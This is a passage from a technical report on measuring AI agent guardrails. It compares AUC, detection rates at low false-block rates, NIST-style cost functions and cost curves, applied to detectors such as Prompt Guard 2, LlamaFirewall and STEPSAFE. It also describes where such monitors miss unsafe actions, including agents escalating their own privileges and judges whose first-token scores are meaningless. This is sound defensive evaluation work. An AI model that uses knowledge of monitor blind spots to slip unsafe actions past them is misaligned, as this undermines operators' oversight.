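Crossing curves are common. Provost and Fawcett cite Andrew Bradley's analysis of six learning methods on six medical data sets, where no method was best throughout on any data set. In their own study with Ron Kohavi, any single method dominated on only one of ten data sets. On another, Satimage, the best choice changed six times among four methods as the relative weight of the two errors shifted. A claim that one guardrail is better should therefore come with the range of false-block rates over which it holds. Some crossings will be noise, especially between close curves from small tests, so it is best to be cautious about claiming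 that either guardrail is better.

### Hand's objection to AUC, and the reply

David Hand, a statistician, made a more basic objection in *Measuring Classifier Performance* (2009). He asked what AUC measures if an operator knows the prices of the two errors and always sets the threshold that minimizes cost. Suppose that a higher score always means a higher probability of danger. Each threshold is then the right one for a single price ratio, as with F1: a threshold of 10% suits a miss that is nine times as bad as a false block. Scale the prices of a miss and a false block so that they add up to 1. Hand showed that

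$$\text{average minimum cost} = 2b(1-b)(1-\text{AUC}),$$

where $b$ is the base rate. The trouble lies in how the average weighs the price ratios. The weight on each ratio is the share of actions to which the guardrail gives the matching probability of danger, and this share differs from one guardrail to another.

The bell-curve guardrails show how large the difference can be. When half of all actions are unsafe, A's scores imply a probability of danger of 10% or less for 24% of actions, compared with 13% for B's. AUC therefore puts 24% of its weight for A, and 13% for B, on cases where allowing an unsafe action is at least nine times as bad as blocking a safe one. This weight shouldn't depend on the guardrail, because the harm from a deleted database is the same whichever guardrail is used.

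Hand's alternative, the H-measure, applies the same weights to every classifier. It averages the minimum loss over different values of a false block's share of the combined severity of one false block and one miss, weighting those values by a symmetric Beta(2,2) distribution. The result is scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than blocking everything or allowing everything. This removes the inconsistency, but the standard weights suit guardrails poorly. Only about 3% of the weight falls on cases in which a miss is at least nine times as bad as a false block. And because C and D are mirror images, the standard H-measure gives them the same grade on balanced data, as AUC does. *A Better Beta for the H Measure of Classification Performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2014) proposed a different default that puts more weight on errors in the rarer class.

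Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011). They dropped Hand's assumption that the operator always picks the best threshold. Suppose that the operator instead takes the score of a randomly chosen case as the threshold, and that the prices vary evenly and independently of that choice. A miss and a false block then count equally on average, and the expected cost is proportional to the average error rate:

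$$\text{average error rate} = \tfrac{1}{2} - b(1-b)(2\,\text{AUC} - 1).$$

The same assumptions now apply to every guardrail, so AUC is consistent. In the ten-action example, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.41. Averaging the errors over the thresholds in the table also gives 41% if the action at the threshold counts as half blocked. For readers who prefer to assume optimal thresholds, Flach and colleagues recommend the area under a cost curve as a simpler alternative to the H-measure.

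Their reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't make AUC a good way to choose a guardrail. An operator who picks a random case's score as the threshold is as likely to block 95% of all actions as 5%. In *When Is the Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve an Appropriate Measure of Classifier Performance?* (2013), Hand and Anagnostopoulos accepted that AUC is coherent when the decision on one case may depend on the others, but thought the assumption AUC then relies on was seldom appropriate. An agent guardrail normally has to decide on each action as it comes, at a threshold someone chose because the false blocks were tolerable.

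AUC is the probability that a guardrail scores a random dangerous case higher than a random safe one. It is useful for checking whether a score carries any information about danger and for tracking changes during training. It is a poor basis for choosing which guardrail to buy, because most of the area comes from thresholds at which no one would run an agent.

### Reading the left edge

In the invented log of 1,000 actions, 20 of them unsafe, a guardrail with a 10% false-block rate stops 98 safe actions and at most 20 unsafe ones. At a 1% rate, it stops about ten safe actions. Nearly every usable setting is therefore at the far left of the curve, but the part beyond 10% covers nine-tenths of the horizontal axis. If two guardrails have the same curve beyond a 1% false-block rate, their AUCs can't differ by more than 0.01, even if one catches every unsafe action at 1% and the other catches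 almost none.

The simplest remedy is to draw a vertical line at the highest tolerable false-block rate and report the detection rate there. Liu did this when comparing injection detectors at a 1% false-alarm rate. Provost and Fawcett call this rule the Neyman-Pearson criterion, after a standard approach to statistical testing, and show three classifiers that each have the highest detection rate at a different limit. If the constraint is a reviewer's time, the limit should apply to the total number of alarms. A reviewer who can handle 50 alarms per 1,000 actions would see about 12 of the 20 unsafe actions with guardrail A and 8 with B.

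A partial AUC covers a range of limits instead of one. It is the area under the curve up to some maximum false-block rate, usually divided by that maximum so that a perfect score is 1. With a maximum of 5%, C has a partial AUC of 0.415 and D has one of 0.042, although their full AUCs are equal. The analyst still has to choose the maximum, and partial AUCs from papers that use different maximums aren't comparable.

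Both methods depend on a small number of safe actions with unusually high scores. In a test with 500 safe actions, the threshold for a 1% false-block rate depends on the five highest scores. Even a guardrail that blocks none of 300 safe actions could have a true false-block rate of 1%, because a guardrail with that rate would block none of them about one time in 20.

A precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of alarms that are justified, against the detection rate. Unlike an ROC curve, it depends on the base rate, so it changes with the mix of test cases. For a given detection rate and base rate, precision rises whenever the false-block rate falls, so a guardrail whose ROC curve is higher everywhere also has the higher precision-recall curve. But the precision-recall curve shows the burden of false alarms directly.

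*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports the area under this curve for a guardrail that screens chat prompts, rather than agents' actions, in the Taiwanese context. Fine-tuning raised the area from 0.654 to 0.970. The paper correctly describes the measure as independent of the threshold, but the measure still depends on the base rate. Unsafe prompts made up 20% of the test set, compared with 7.18% of the data pool built to resemble real conversations. At its reported setting, the original model had a precision of 84% on the test set. With the same false-positive and false-negative rates and 7.18% unsafe prompts, its precision would be about 62%, while the fine-tuned model's would fall only from 99% to 97%. The test set's higher share of unsafe prompts therefore makes the original model look better than it would in use, and makes the improvement look smaller.

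In *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*, Martin, Doddington and colleagues (1997) designed another plot for tests of speech technology, the detection error trade-off (DET) plot. It shows the miss rate against the false-block rate, so lower is better on both axes. Each percentage is placed at the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, which stretches the axes near 0% and 100%. The distance from 10% to 50% is about 44 times the distance from 0.1% to 1% on an ordinary axis, but only 1.7 times on a DET axis.

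The stretching also turns bell-curve guardrails into straight lines. Write $z(x)$ for the position of a rate $x$ on the stretched axis, and $\mu$ again for the mean score of unsafe actions. Then

$$z(\text{miss rate}) + z(\text{false-block rate}) = -\mu$$

at every threshold. A and B appear as two parallel lines, with A closer to the lower left. A line with a different slope suggests that safe and unsafe scores have different spreads, and a bend suggests that at least one group isn't bell-shaped. The plot contains the same information as the ROC curve and has no place for a rate of exactly zero, so it suits large tests better than small ones.

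### Prompt Guard's two figures

One widely available release for agent security reports both the area under the ROC curve and a point at the curve's left edge. Meta's *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) introduced LlamaFirewall, an open-source framework of security checks that Meta uses in production, and Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier in two sizes. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the framework combines Prompt Guard 2 with a check on the agent's reasoning and a scanner for insecure code.

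Prompt Guard 2 labels incoming text as benign or malicious before the agent proposes anything. Its model card, as reproduced in hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, gives results from AgentDojo and from a private benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to override a model's safety training. For AgentDojo, attack prevention is the proportional drop in successful attacks when the detector reduces the agent's utility by 3%.

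| Model | AUC, English | Detection at 1% false positives, English | AUC, multilingual | Attack prevention on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 0.983 | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 0.995 | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 0.942 | 78.4% |

Judged by English AUC alone, all three detectors look excellent, and the larger new version scores 0.011 higher than the first version. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the larger version's detection rate is 76 percentage points higher.

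The two columns together also show that the first version separated most attacks from most benign prompts, but scored a small group of benign prompts higher than most of the attacks. The area above its curve is 0.013. Its detection rate was at most 21.2% up to a 1% false-positive rate, so that part of the curve accounts for at least 0.008 of the missing area, leaving little for the other 99% of the axis. Even allowing for rounding, the first version must have caught at least 86% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The model card attributes the improvement to a new training objective that reliably gives the highest scores to prompts resembling known attacks.

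The AgentDojo column is a useful check on both measures. With the utility loss fixed, the first version still prevented 67.6% of attacks, compared with 22.2% for a detector from ProtectAI, so its 21.2% on the private benchmark exaggerates how weak it was in that setting. In the multilingual column, the smaller new model scores below the first version. The model card gives no multilingual detection rate at 1% false positives, although the English results for Prompt Guard show that an AUC can hide a low one.

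LlamaFirewall's other check on the agent, AlignmentCheck, is closer to a guardrail on actions because it compares the agent's reasoning and tool calls with the user's goal. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the release, reports a single operating point for AlignmentCheck, 83% detection at a 2.5% false-positive rate on a proprietary dataset. The summary also reports that the whole framework cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%. As of August 2026, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a page in Meta's developer documentation, still listed version 2 as the updated model and advised users of the original to switch.

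## How can the costs of misses and false blocks enter the comparison?

An ROC curve shows the pairs of error rates that a guardrail can reach. To choose among them, an operator also needs to know how much worse a miss is than a false block, and how often the agent proposes something unsafe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has dealt with the same choice in its speaker-recognition evaluations, which began in 1996. In each trial, a system decides whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. Failing to recognize the person is a miss, and mistaking someone else for that person is a false alarm.

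### The detection-cost function

NIST (2006) scored systems with a detection-cost function, which its later evaluations kept:

$$C = C_{\text{miss}}\; b\; m \;+\; C_{\text{FA}}\,(1-b)\, f.$$

Here $m$ is the miss rate, $f$ is the false-alarm rate, $b$ is the base rate, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{FA}}$ are the prices of the two errors. For a guardrail, the unsafe action takes the place of the speaker, and $f$ is the false-block rate. Only the ratio of the prices affects a ranking, so it is convenient to set a false block at 1 and write $k$ for the price of a miss, counted in false blocks:

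$$C = k\,b\,m + (1-b)\,f.$$

The guardrail in the invented log of 1,000 actions missed 4 of 20 unsafe actions and blocked 49 safe ones. If a miss is as bad as 10 false blocks, the 4 misses count as 40 false blocks, and adding the 49 actual ones gives a total of 89.

That number means little without something to compare it with. NIST divides the cost by that of the better of two policies that ignore the input, always answering yes and always answering no. In the log, allowing everything would cost 200 and blocking everything 980, so the normalized cost is 89/200, or about 0.45. A normalized cost above 1 means that the operator would do better with one of the trivial policies. When allowing everything is the cheaper of the two, as it is here, the normalized cost simplifies to

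$$C_{\text{norm}} = m + \beta f, \qquad \beta = \frac{1-b}{k\,b}.$$

One percentage point of false-block rate counts as much as $\beta$ points of miss rate. In the log, $\beta$ is 4.9, so a miss rate of 0.20 and a false-block rate of 0.05 again give 0.20 + 4.9 × 0.05, or about 0.45.

On an ROC plot, points with the same cost lie on a straight iso-cost line with slope $\beta$. The lowest-cost setting is where the highest of these parallel lines touches the curve, which is always at a corner of the convex hull. If unsafe actions are rare or missing them has a low cost, the lines are steep and touch the curve near its left edge. If misses have a very high cost, the lines are nearly flat and touch it at a strict setting. Youden's J corresponds to a slope of 1. Gu and colleagues draw lines of equal J across their plot of safety against utility, and a reader with different costs would have to change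 the slope of those lines.

### The best threshold, and the one the developer chose

If a guardrail's scores are accurate probabilities of danger and a miss is as bad as $k$ false blocks, the best threshold is $1/(1+k)$. With $k = 10$, the threshold is about 9%.

The probability that an action is unsafe depends on a base rate, and a developer may not know the customer's base rate. The developer can instead report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the action were unsafe than if it were safe. Setting the threshold for this ratio at $\beta$ minimizes the expected cost of errors. NIST (2016) asked every team for the natural logarithm of the ratio and applied the threshold $\log\beta$ itself. The same scores can then serve users with different error costs and base rates.

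For the bell-curve guardrails A and B, the logarithm of the ratio is $\mu x - \mu^2/2$ at a score of $x$, so the cheapest threshold is

$$\tau = \frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{\ln\beta}{\mu}.$$

With 2% of actions unsafe and a miss as bad as 10 false blocks, this gives about 1.80 for A and 1.81 for B. The normalized costs are:

| | At the developer's threshold | At the cheapest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.60 |
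| B | 1.67 | 0.79 |

NIST reports both numbers for every system, as the actual cost and the minimum cost. B's actual cost is well above 1, so with these costs for misses and false blocks, its customers would be better off without it. Moving B's badly placed threshold would remove just over half of its actual cost. The remaining 0.79 is still higher than A's 0.60 because B is worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

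A researcher comparing methods will care mostly about the minimum cost, but a customer who can't change the threshold is affected by the actual cost. NIST's 2006 plan requires a yes-or-no decision on every trial because choosing a threshold is a necessary part of a detection system and a hard research problem. Doddington (2012), in *The role of score calibration in speaker recognition*, likewise separates the accuracy of a system's decisions from the discriminating power of the underlying algorithm. The minimum is slightly optimistic because it uses the best threshold for the test data, chosen with hindsight. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a speaker challenge held in 2026, uses the minimum as its secondary measure.

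NIST's plans also describe a measure that needs no prices. For a system that reports likelihood ratios $s$, it averages a logarithmic penalty over the two kinds of trial:

$$C_{\text{llr}} = \frac{1}{2\log 2}\left(\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{target}}\log\!\Big(1+\frac{1}{s}\Big) + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{non-target}}\log(1+s)\right).$$

A system that always answers $s=1$, meaning that the evidence favors neither side, gets a value of exactly 1. Confident errors raise the value quickly, so the measure penalizes badly calibrated scores as well as scores in the wrong order. It suits a developer who doesn't know what misses and false blocks cost customers, but a buyer who knows these costs can choose better by comparing systems on the cost itself.

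### How NIST changed its prices

NIST has changed its settings several times. The last column below gives $\beta$, the number of points of miss rate that count as much as one point of false-alarm rate.

| Evaluation | Price of a miss | Price of a false alarm | Base rate | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 2010, core test | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 999 |
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | 1% and 0.5%, averaged | 99 and 199 |
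| 2018, telephone | 1 | 1 | 1% and 0.5%, averaged | 99 and 199 |
| 2018, sound from video | 1 | 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1% and 0.5%, averaged | 99 and 199 |

NIST (2010) cut both the cost of a miss and the assumed base rate to a tenth. Because the cost function multiplies the two, false alarms became about a hundred times as important relative to misses. Martin and Greenberg (2010), in *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)*, explain that the new function emphasizes low false-alarm rates and is usually minimized at a rate between 0.01% and 0.1%. Doddington calls this the region of interest for intelligence applications. At higher rates, an analyst searching a large volume of calls for one voice would have to listen to many calls from other people.

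Greenberg, Martin and colleagues (2011), in *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation*, saw false-alarm rates fall in many systems and suggested that the new measure may have helped to focus research on false alarms. The measure also required larger tests. Martin and Greenberg cite a rule of thumb that measuring an error rate takes about 30 observed errors, so measuring a 0.1% false-alarm rate takes about 30,000 trials without the target speaker. NIST supplied about 300,000 per condition where it could. By the same rule, the 10,000 ordinary tool calls in Anthropic's test of auto mode are enough to measure a false-block rate of 0.3% but not 0.1%.

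NIST did not explain the milder settings in its 2016 plan, but they may be partly due to the difficulty of measuring such low rates. NIST (2018) added a base rate of 5% for sound taken from online video, and NIST (2024) used the two lower rates throughout. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) still describes the 2024 evaluation as the latest in the series.

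Three of NIST's practices would help with guardrails. In 2010 it kept computing the old cost alongside the new one so that teams could compare results across years. It also sets the base rate separately from the mix of test cases. In one condition of the 2010 core test, about 2.3% of trials had the target speaker, but the cost function used a base rate of 0.1%. A guardrail developer can likewise test on plenty of unsafe actions and report the cost at a realistic base rate. Since 2016, NIST has also computed the cost within groups of trials, defined by factors such as sex and phone number, and averaged the results, which prevents one large group from dominating the score.

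### Fourteen guardrails at three sets of prices

The main results in *STEPSAFE* are detailed enough for the same calculation. Gu and colleagues took their 4,033 recorded runs from five existing benchmarks. Each guardrail judged every proposed action using the preceding steps. An alarm was either a decision to stop or a question to the user with a stated risk of at least 50 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Luna marked the last step at which an intervention could still have prevented the harm, and an alarm after that step earned no credit. Luna was also one of the guardrails under test, but its marks affected only the timing, because the benchmarks' labels determined which runs were unsafe.

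The test covered four general-purpose models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and Claude Sonnet 5) and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, all with the same monitoring prompt. It also covered two classifiers of harmful text (Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard), three guardrails that judge single steps (StepGuard, TS-Guard and SafePred), two that judge whole runs (AgentDoG and ShieldAgent), and STEPSAFE in two sizes.

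The table uses the attack success rate as the miss rate and the share of safe runs flagged as the false-block rate. The first three columns of figures come from Gu and colleagues. The costs are this report's own calculations from those columns, given per run in units of one false block.

| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Safe runs flagged | J × 100 | Cost: half unsafe, miss = 5 | Cost: 1% unsafe, miss = 5 | Cost: 1% unsafe, miss = 100 |
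|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% | 66.6 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% | 64.0 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19.0% | 23.4% | 57.6 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | 25.1% | 55.7 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| STEPSAFE-8B | 21.7% | 25.2% | 54.4 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| STEPSAFE-4B | 27.6% | 20.0% | 53.0 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% | 46.2 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
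| TS-Guard | 39.4% | 24.2% | 37.2 | 1.11 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% | 34.8 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% | 30.8 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SafePred | 36.1% | 34.8% | 30.1 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 19.1% | 28.9 | 1.27 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 35.9% | 28.5 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6% | 51.3% | −7.6 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 1.26 |
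| Block everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| No guardrail | 100% | 0% | 0 | 2.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

If half the runs are unsafe and a miss is as bad as five false blocks, ShieldAgent's expected loss is 0.44 false blocks per run, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is 0.54. J ranks Sol far ahead because, on balanced data, it gives both errors equal weight, which hides the value of ShieldAgent's low miss rate. Blocking every run gives a loss of 0.50, so under these assumptions ShieldAgent is only slightly better than switching the agent off, and Sol is slightly worse.

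If only 1% of runs are unsafe and the costs of a miss and a false block stay the same, having no guardrail gives the lowest total cost. Among 1,000 runs, ten are unsafe, and letting all ten through costs 50. Claude Sonnet 5 would prevent about eight of them, reducing that cost by 39, but it would also flag 114 safe runs. Every other guardrail in the table flags even more safe runs.

A miss that deletes a database is worse than five false blocks. If a miss counts as much as 100 false blocks, Claude Sonnet 5 has the lowest cost, slightly below Sol's. That gap is too small to trust because it depends on how the analyst counts misses. J includes alarms at any step on all five benchmarks, whereas the attack success rate requires a timely alarm, and the paper's evaluation protocol lists harm-step labels for only four of the five. Miss rates calculated from J are 15.9% for Sol and 24.5% for Sonnet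 5, which put Sol ahead with a cost of 0.33 against 0.36. Using the rate calculated from J also lowers Sol's cost on balanced data to 0.49, just below the cost of blocking everything, but ShieldAgent's cost on that data is still lower than Sol's.

The calculation also counts each flagged safe run as one false block, whatever happens next. The runs were recordings, so the agent could not try another way to finish its task. If most agents would recover after a block, false blocks do less harm than the table implies, which is equivalent to giving each miss more weight.

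### When unsafe runs are rare

The base rate of unsafe runs can make a guardrail much less useful than its test result suggests, even before anyone weighs misses against false blocks. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, used language models to write 9,429 runs of coding agents based on 127 patterns of security incidents. Each unsafe run has a label at the step where the agent departs from its task. A guardrail sees the run one step at a time, and only its first alarm counts.

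The best of the four main guardrails in the test was GPT-4.1-mini with a structured safety prompt. On 216 held-out runs, half of them unsafe, it caught 103 of 108 unsafe runs (95.4%) and raised false alarms on 6 of 108 safe ones (5.6%). Felicia and colleagues then calculated its precision at a base rate of 8.1%, the share of unsafe runs in their larger test corpus, and got about 0.60. The same two error rates give very different results at other base rates:

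| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per justified alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.06 |
| 8.1% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 15% | 5.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 59 |

The last column is also a break-even price. A guardrail beats having none if the misses it prevents are worth more than the false blocks it causes, that is, if $k\,b\,d > (1-b)f$, where $d$ is the detection rate. Rearranged, the condition is

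$$k > \frac{(1-b)f}{b\,d} = \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

At a 0.1% base rate, this guardrail is worth having only if a miss is at least 59 times as bad as a false alarm. A leaked access key may well be that bad, so low precision alone doesn't make a guardrail useless. At an 8.1% base rate, the guardrail is worth having even if a miss is somewhat less serious than a false alarm.

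Felicia and colleagues call 8.1% conservative because other agent benchmarks report failure rates of 24% or more, but those benchmarks contain tasks designed to provoke failures. Few people would keep using an agent that failed in one of every twelve ordinary runs, so the lower rows of the table are probably closer to everyday use.

All of these rows also rest on only six false alarms, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is wide, from about 2.6% to 11.6%. At a 0.1% base rate, this means a miss would have to be somewhere between 27 and 121 times as bad as a false block for the guardrail to break even. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the same guardrail caught only 62% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 36.4% of safe ones. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to harder safe runs in that set, which came from templates they had used during development. With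 those rates, precision at an 8.1% base rate would be 13%.

*StepShield* also shows why a miss needs a careful definition. A guardrail with 847 text patterns flagged 86.1% of unsafe runs and 77.8% of safe ones. Of the unsafe runs it flagged, only 23% had their first alarm within three steps after the agent went wrong; alarms at random steps would have given 24%. Most of its alarms came earlier, on harmless steps. If only alarms within that window counted, its miss rate would be about 80% instead of 14%. Gu and colleagues, however, credit early alarms because stopping the run prevents the harm. Either rule is defensible in a cost calculation if the test also includes safe runs, where a guardrail that fires early by accident will have a high false-block rate.

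### Showing a range of prices

A single cost applies to one price and one base rate. In speaker recognition, AGNITIO, BUT and CRIM, a joint team in the 2010 evaluation, plotted actual and minimum cost against the base rate to see where its systems were well calibrated. Two computer scientists, Chris Drummond and Robert Holte, designed a more general plot, the cost curve. Its horizontal axis combines the price and the base rate into the share of the possible cost that comes from misses:

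$$x = \frac{k\,b}{k\,b + (1-b)}, \qquad \text{cost} = x\,m + (1-x)\,f.$$

The plot shows cost as a fraction of the worst possible cost, which comes from getting every case wrong. A guardrail setting is a point on an ROC plot, but here it is a straight line from the false-block rate on the left edge to the miss rate on the right. The diagonal rising from 0 to 1 represents having no guardrail, and the one falling from 1 to 0 represents blocking everything. At any $x$, the lowest line marks the choice with the lowest cost.

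Applied to the attack success rates and utility figures in *STEPSAFE*, the plot leaves only three of the fourteen guardrails on the lower edge:

| Cheapest choice | $x$ | Price of a miss, half unsafe | Price of a miss, 1% unsafe | Price of a miss, 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | below 0.13 | below 0.15 | below 15 | below 148 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.13–0.59 | 0.15–1.4 | 15–141 | 148–1,430 |
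| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59–0.78 | 1.4–3.6 | 141–356 | 1,430–3,590 |
| ShieldAgent | 0.78–0.88 | 3.6–7.4 | 356–731 | 3,590–7,380 |
| Block everything | above 0.88 | above 7.4 | above 731 | above 7,380 |

The boundaries are less exact than they look. With the miss rates implied by J, Sol would overtake Sonnet 5 at a price of about 69 instead of 141 when 1% of runs are unsafe. The other eleven guardrails could also reach the lower edge at settings that Gu and colleagues didn't test. A buyer who needs to run the model on private hardware would leave the closed models out of the plot. With 1% of runs unsafe, STEPSAFE-4B would then be cheapest at prices from about 27 to 87, and STEPSAFE-8B from about 87 to 234.

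Medical researchers more often use decision curves, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 for models that predict disease. They start from the probability $t$ at which a doctor would just be willing to treat a patient. A doctor who would treat at a 10% risk is in effect accepting nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. As with a guardrail's best threshold, $t = 1/(1+k)$. The curve plots net benefit against $t$:

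$$\text{net benefit} = b\,d - (1-b)\,f\,\frac{t}{1-t} = b\,d - \frac{(1-b)\,f}{k}.$$

If a miss is as bad as 10 false blocks, the guardrail's 49 false blocks in the invented log are as bad as 4.9 misses. The guardrail also stopped 16 unsafe actions, so its net benefit is about 11 per 1,000 actions, the same as stopping 11 unsafe actions with no false blocks. Having no guardrail gives a net benefit of zero, and blocking everything gives −78.

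Net benefit and detection cost rank guardrails the same way for a given base rate and ratio of miss cost to false-block cost, since $C = k(b - \text{net benefit})$, where $b$ is the base rate and $k$ is a positive constant. A decision curve has the more concrete unit but holds for only one base rate, while a cost curve covers every combination of cost ratio and base rate. A standard decision curve applies the threshold $t$ to the model's own probabilities, so poor calibration lowers the curve, just as it raises NIST's actual cost. The lower edge of a cost curve uses the best available setting at each point, as NIST's minimum cost does. If a guardrail gives only verdicts, its detection and false-block rates are the same at every $t$, but both plots can still show the cost ratios at which it is worth using.

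### The objection that nobody knows the price of a harm

A developer may object that this depends on a number nobody has. There is no accepted figure for how much worse a leaked customer list is than an interrupted afternoon, and a made-up figure could make the result look more precise than it is.

Every threshold and composite score implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false block, even when the report doesn't state one. Ranking by J when 1% of actions are unsafe treats one miss as being as bad as 99 false blocks. If the report states the weight it uses, readers who disagree can recalculate with their own. NIST also chose its settings, and developers seem to have responded to them, which is a reason to make such choices openly.

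A rough estimate of how many false blocks are as bad as one miss is often enough to choose a guardrail. When 1% of runs are unsafe, Claude Sonnet 5 is the best choice in the table over nearly a tenfold range of this ratio. Suppose that a false block wastes two minutes and that a typical unsafe action takes an eight-hour day to repair. A miss is then as bad as 240 false blocks, and GPT-5.6 Sol is the best choice. It remains so if the repair takes anywhere from about five to twelve hours. If no amount of saved time could justify a leak, as some people would say, the ratio is above every boundary in the table, and the best choice is to block everything or not use the agent.

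The objection is stronger against giving every miss the same weight. Unsafe actions range from wasting a cloud server to losing a company's records, and the average miss rate can hide which of them a guardrail lets through. Suppose 18 of the 20 unsafe actions in a log are minor, each as bad as 10 false blocks, and the other two are disasters, each as bad as 1,000. A guardrail that misses four minor actions has a miss rate of 20% and does as much harm as 40 false blocks, while one that misses a single disaster has a miss rate of 5% and does as much harm as 1,000.

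The cost function can handle this if the analyst gives each type of harm $j$ its own base rate, price and miss rate:

$$C = \sum_j k_j\, b_j\, m_j + (1-b)\,f.$$

Damage is easier to estimate for each type of harm separately, because a security team can judge the damage from a leaked key more readily than the damage from an average unsafe action. Miss rates also differ by type. Felicia and colleagues divide their unsafe runs into six categories, and one rule-based guardrail caught 24% of unsafe runs overall but none of those with privilege escalation, where an agent gives itself extra access. But miss rates are harder to measure by category, because the held-out test has only about 18 unsafe runs in each. Even a guardrail that caught all 18 could have a true miss rate of 15%. For the rarest and most damaging harms, uncertainty about the miss rate can therefore matter as much as uncertainty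 about the damage. False blocks can also do more harm as they accumulate, because a reviewer who has dismissed many false alarms may start to approve actions without reading them.

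## How can guardrails be compared when there is no threshold to turn?

A guardrail that gives only verdicts appears on a cost curve as a single straight line, which doesn't show how it would perform if it were stricter or more lenient. Many guardrails give only verdicts. A rule that denies any command containing `rm -rf` either matches or doesn't. A sandbox that confines an agent to its project folder blocks every write outside it, whether the file is a scratch note or a password store. A language model acting as a judge often replies with a single word, and the program that reads the reply discards the probabilities behind it.

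A researcher can try to get more than one operating point from such a guardrail by recovering a score from those probabilities. If that fails, the researcher can change the rules, instructions or training, and test again.

### Reading a score from the answer

OpenGuardrails is an open-source platform that screens the text going into and out of language models. Its judge answers "safe" or "unsafe", and Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, compute a score from the first token (word or piece of a word) of that answer. If $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the raw values, or logits, that the model gives to the two words, then

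$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}.$$

The guardrail flags the text if this probability reaches a threshold, for which Wang and Li suggest 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. If the logit for "safe" is 0.4 higher than the logit for "unsafe", the model prints "safe", but $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ is 0.40, so the guardrail flags the text at a threshold of 0.3 and passes it at 0.5. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses a more general version that adds up the probabilities of all the tokens expressing each answer, and it describes the printed verdict as a one-bit degradation of this score.

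Wang and Li contrast their system with Qwen3Guard, which has only two settings. Its strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and its loose mode treats it as safe. They say that Qwen3Guard can't have an adjustable threshold because its reply begins with the label "Safety:". That rules out a threshold on the first token, but the model also assigns probabilities to the word after the label.

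Even when a guardrail has only two settings, the choice between them can matter more than the choice of product. On English prompts, OpenGuardrails has an average F1 of 87.1 over six test sets, compared with 83.9 for the largest Qwen3Guard in strict mode and 84.3 in loose mode. But loose mode is much better on ToxicChat (82.8 against 68.9), and strict mode is much better on Aegis (91.4 against 76.0). Choosing the better mode for each test set would raise Qwen3Guard's average to 88.3. That choice uses hindsight, and OpenGuardrails might gain as much if its threshold were chosen the same way, so the averages don't show which model is better.

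Reading the score from the wrong position in the output can give a meaningless number. *Unread or Unenforced?*, a 2026 paper on content guards, describes a guardrail that prints two line breaks before its verdict. Reading the probabilities at the first position gave it a block rate of zero, although it blocks almost everything. The paper therefore reports how much of the total probability falls on the two verdict words, and treats a value well below one as a measurement error.

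*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Three judges from the Qwen3 family would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When forced to choose with the first token on those pairs, they picked the same position before and after the responses were swapped 89.7% of the time, almost always the response shown first. When they wrote out their answers, they did so 47.5% of the time. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of the ten conditions, so accuracy alone would rarely reveal the problem. A guardrail that judges one action can't favor the response shown first, but forcing a verdict from its first token could still produce a number before the model has reached a judgment.

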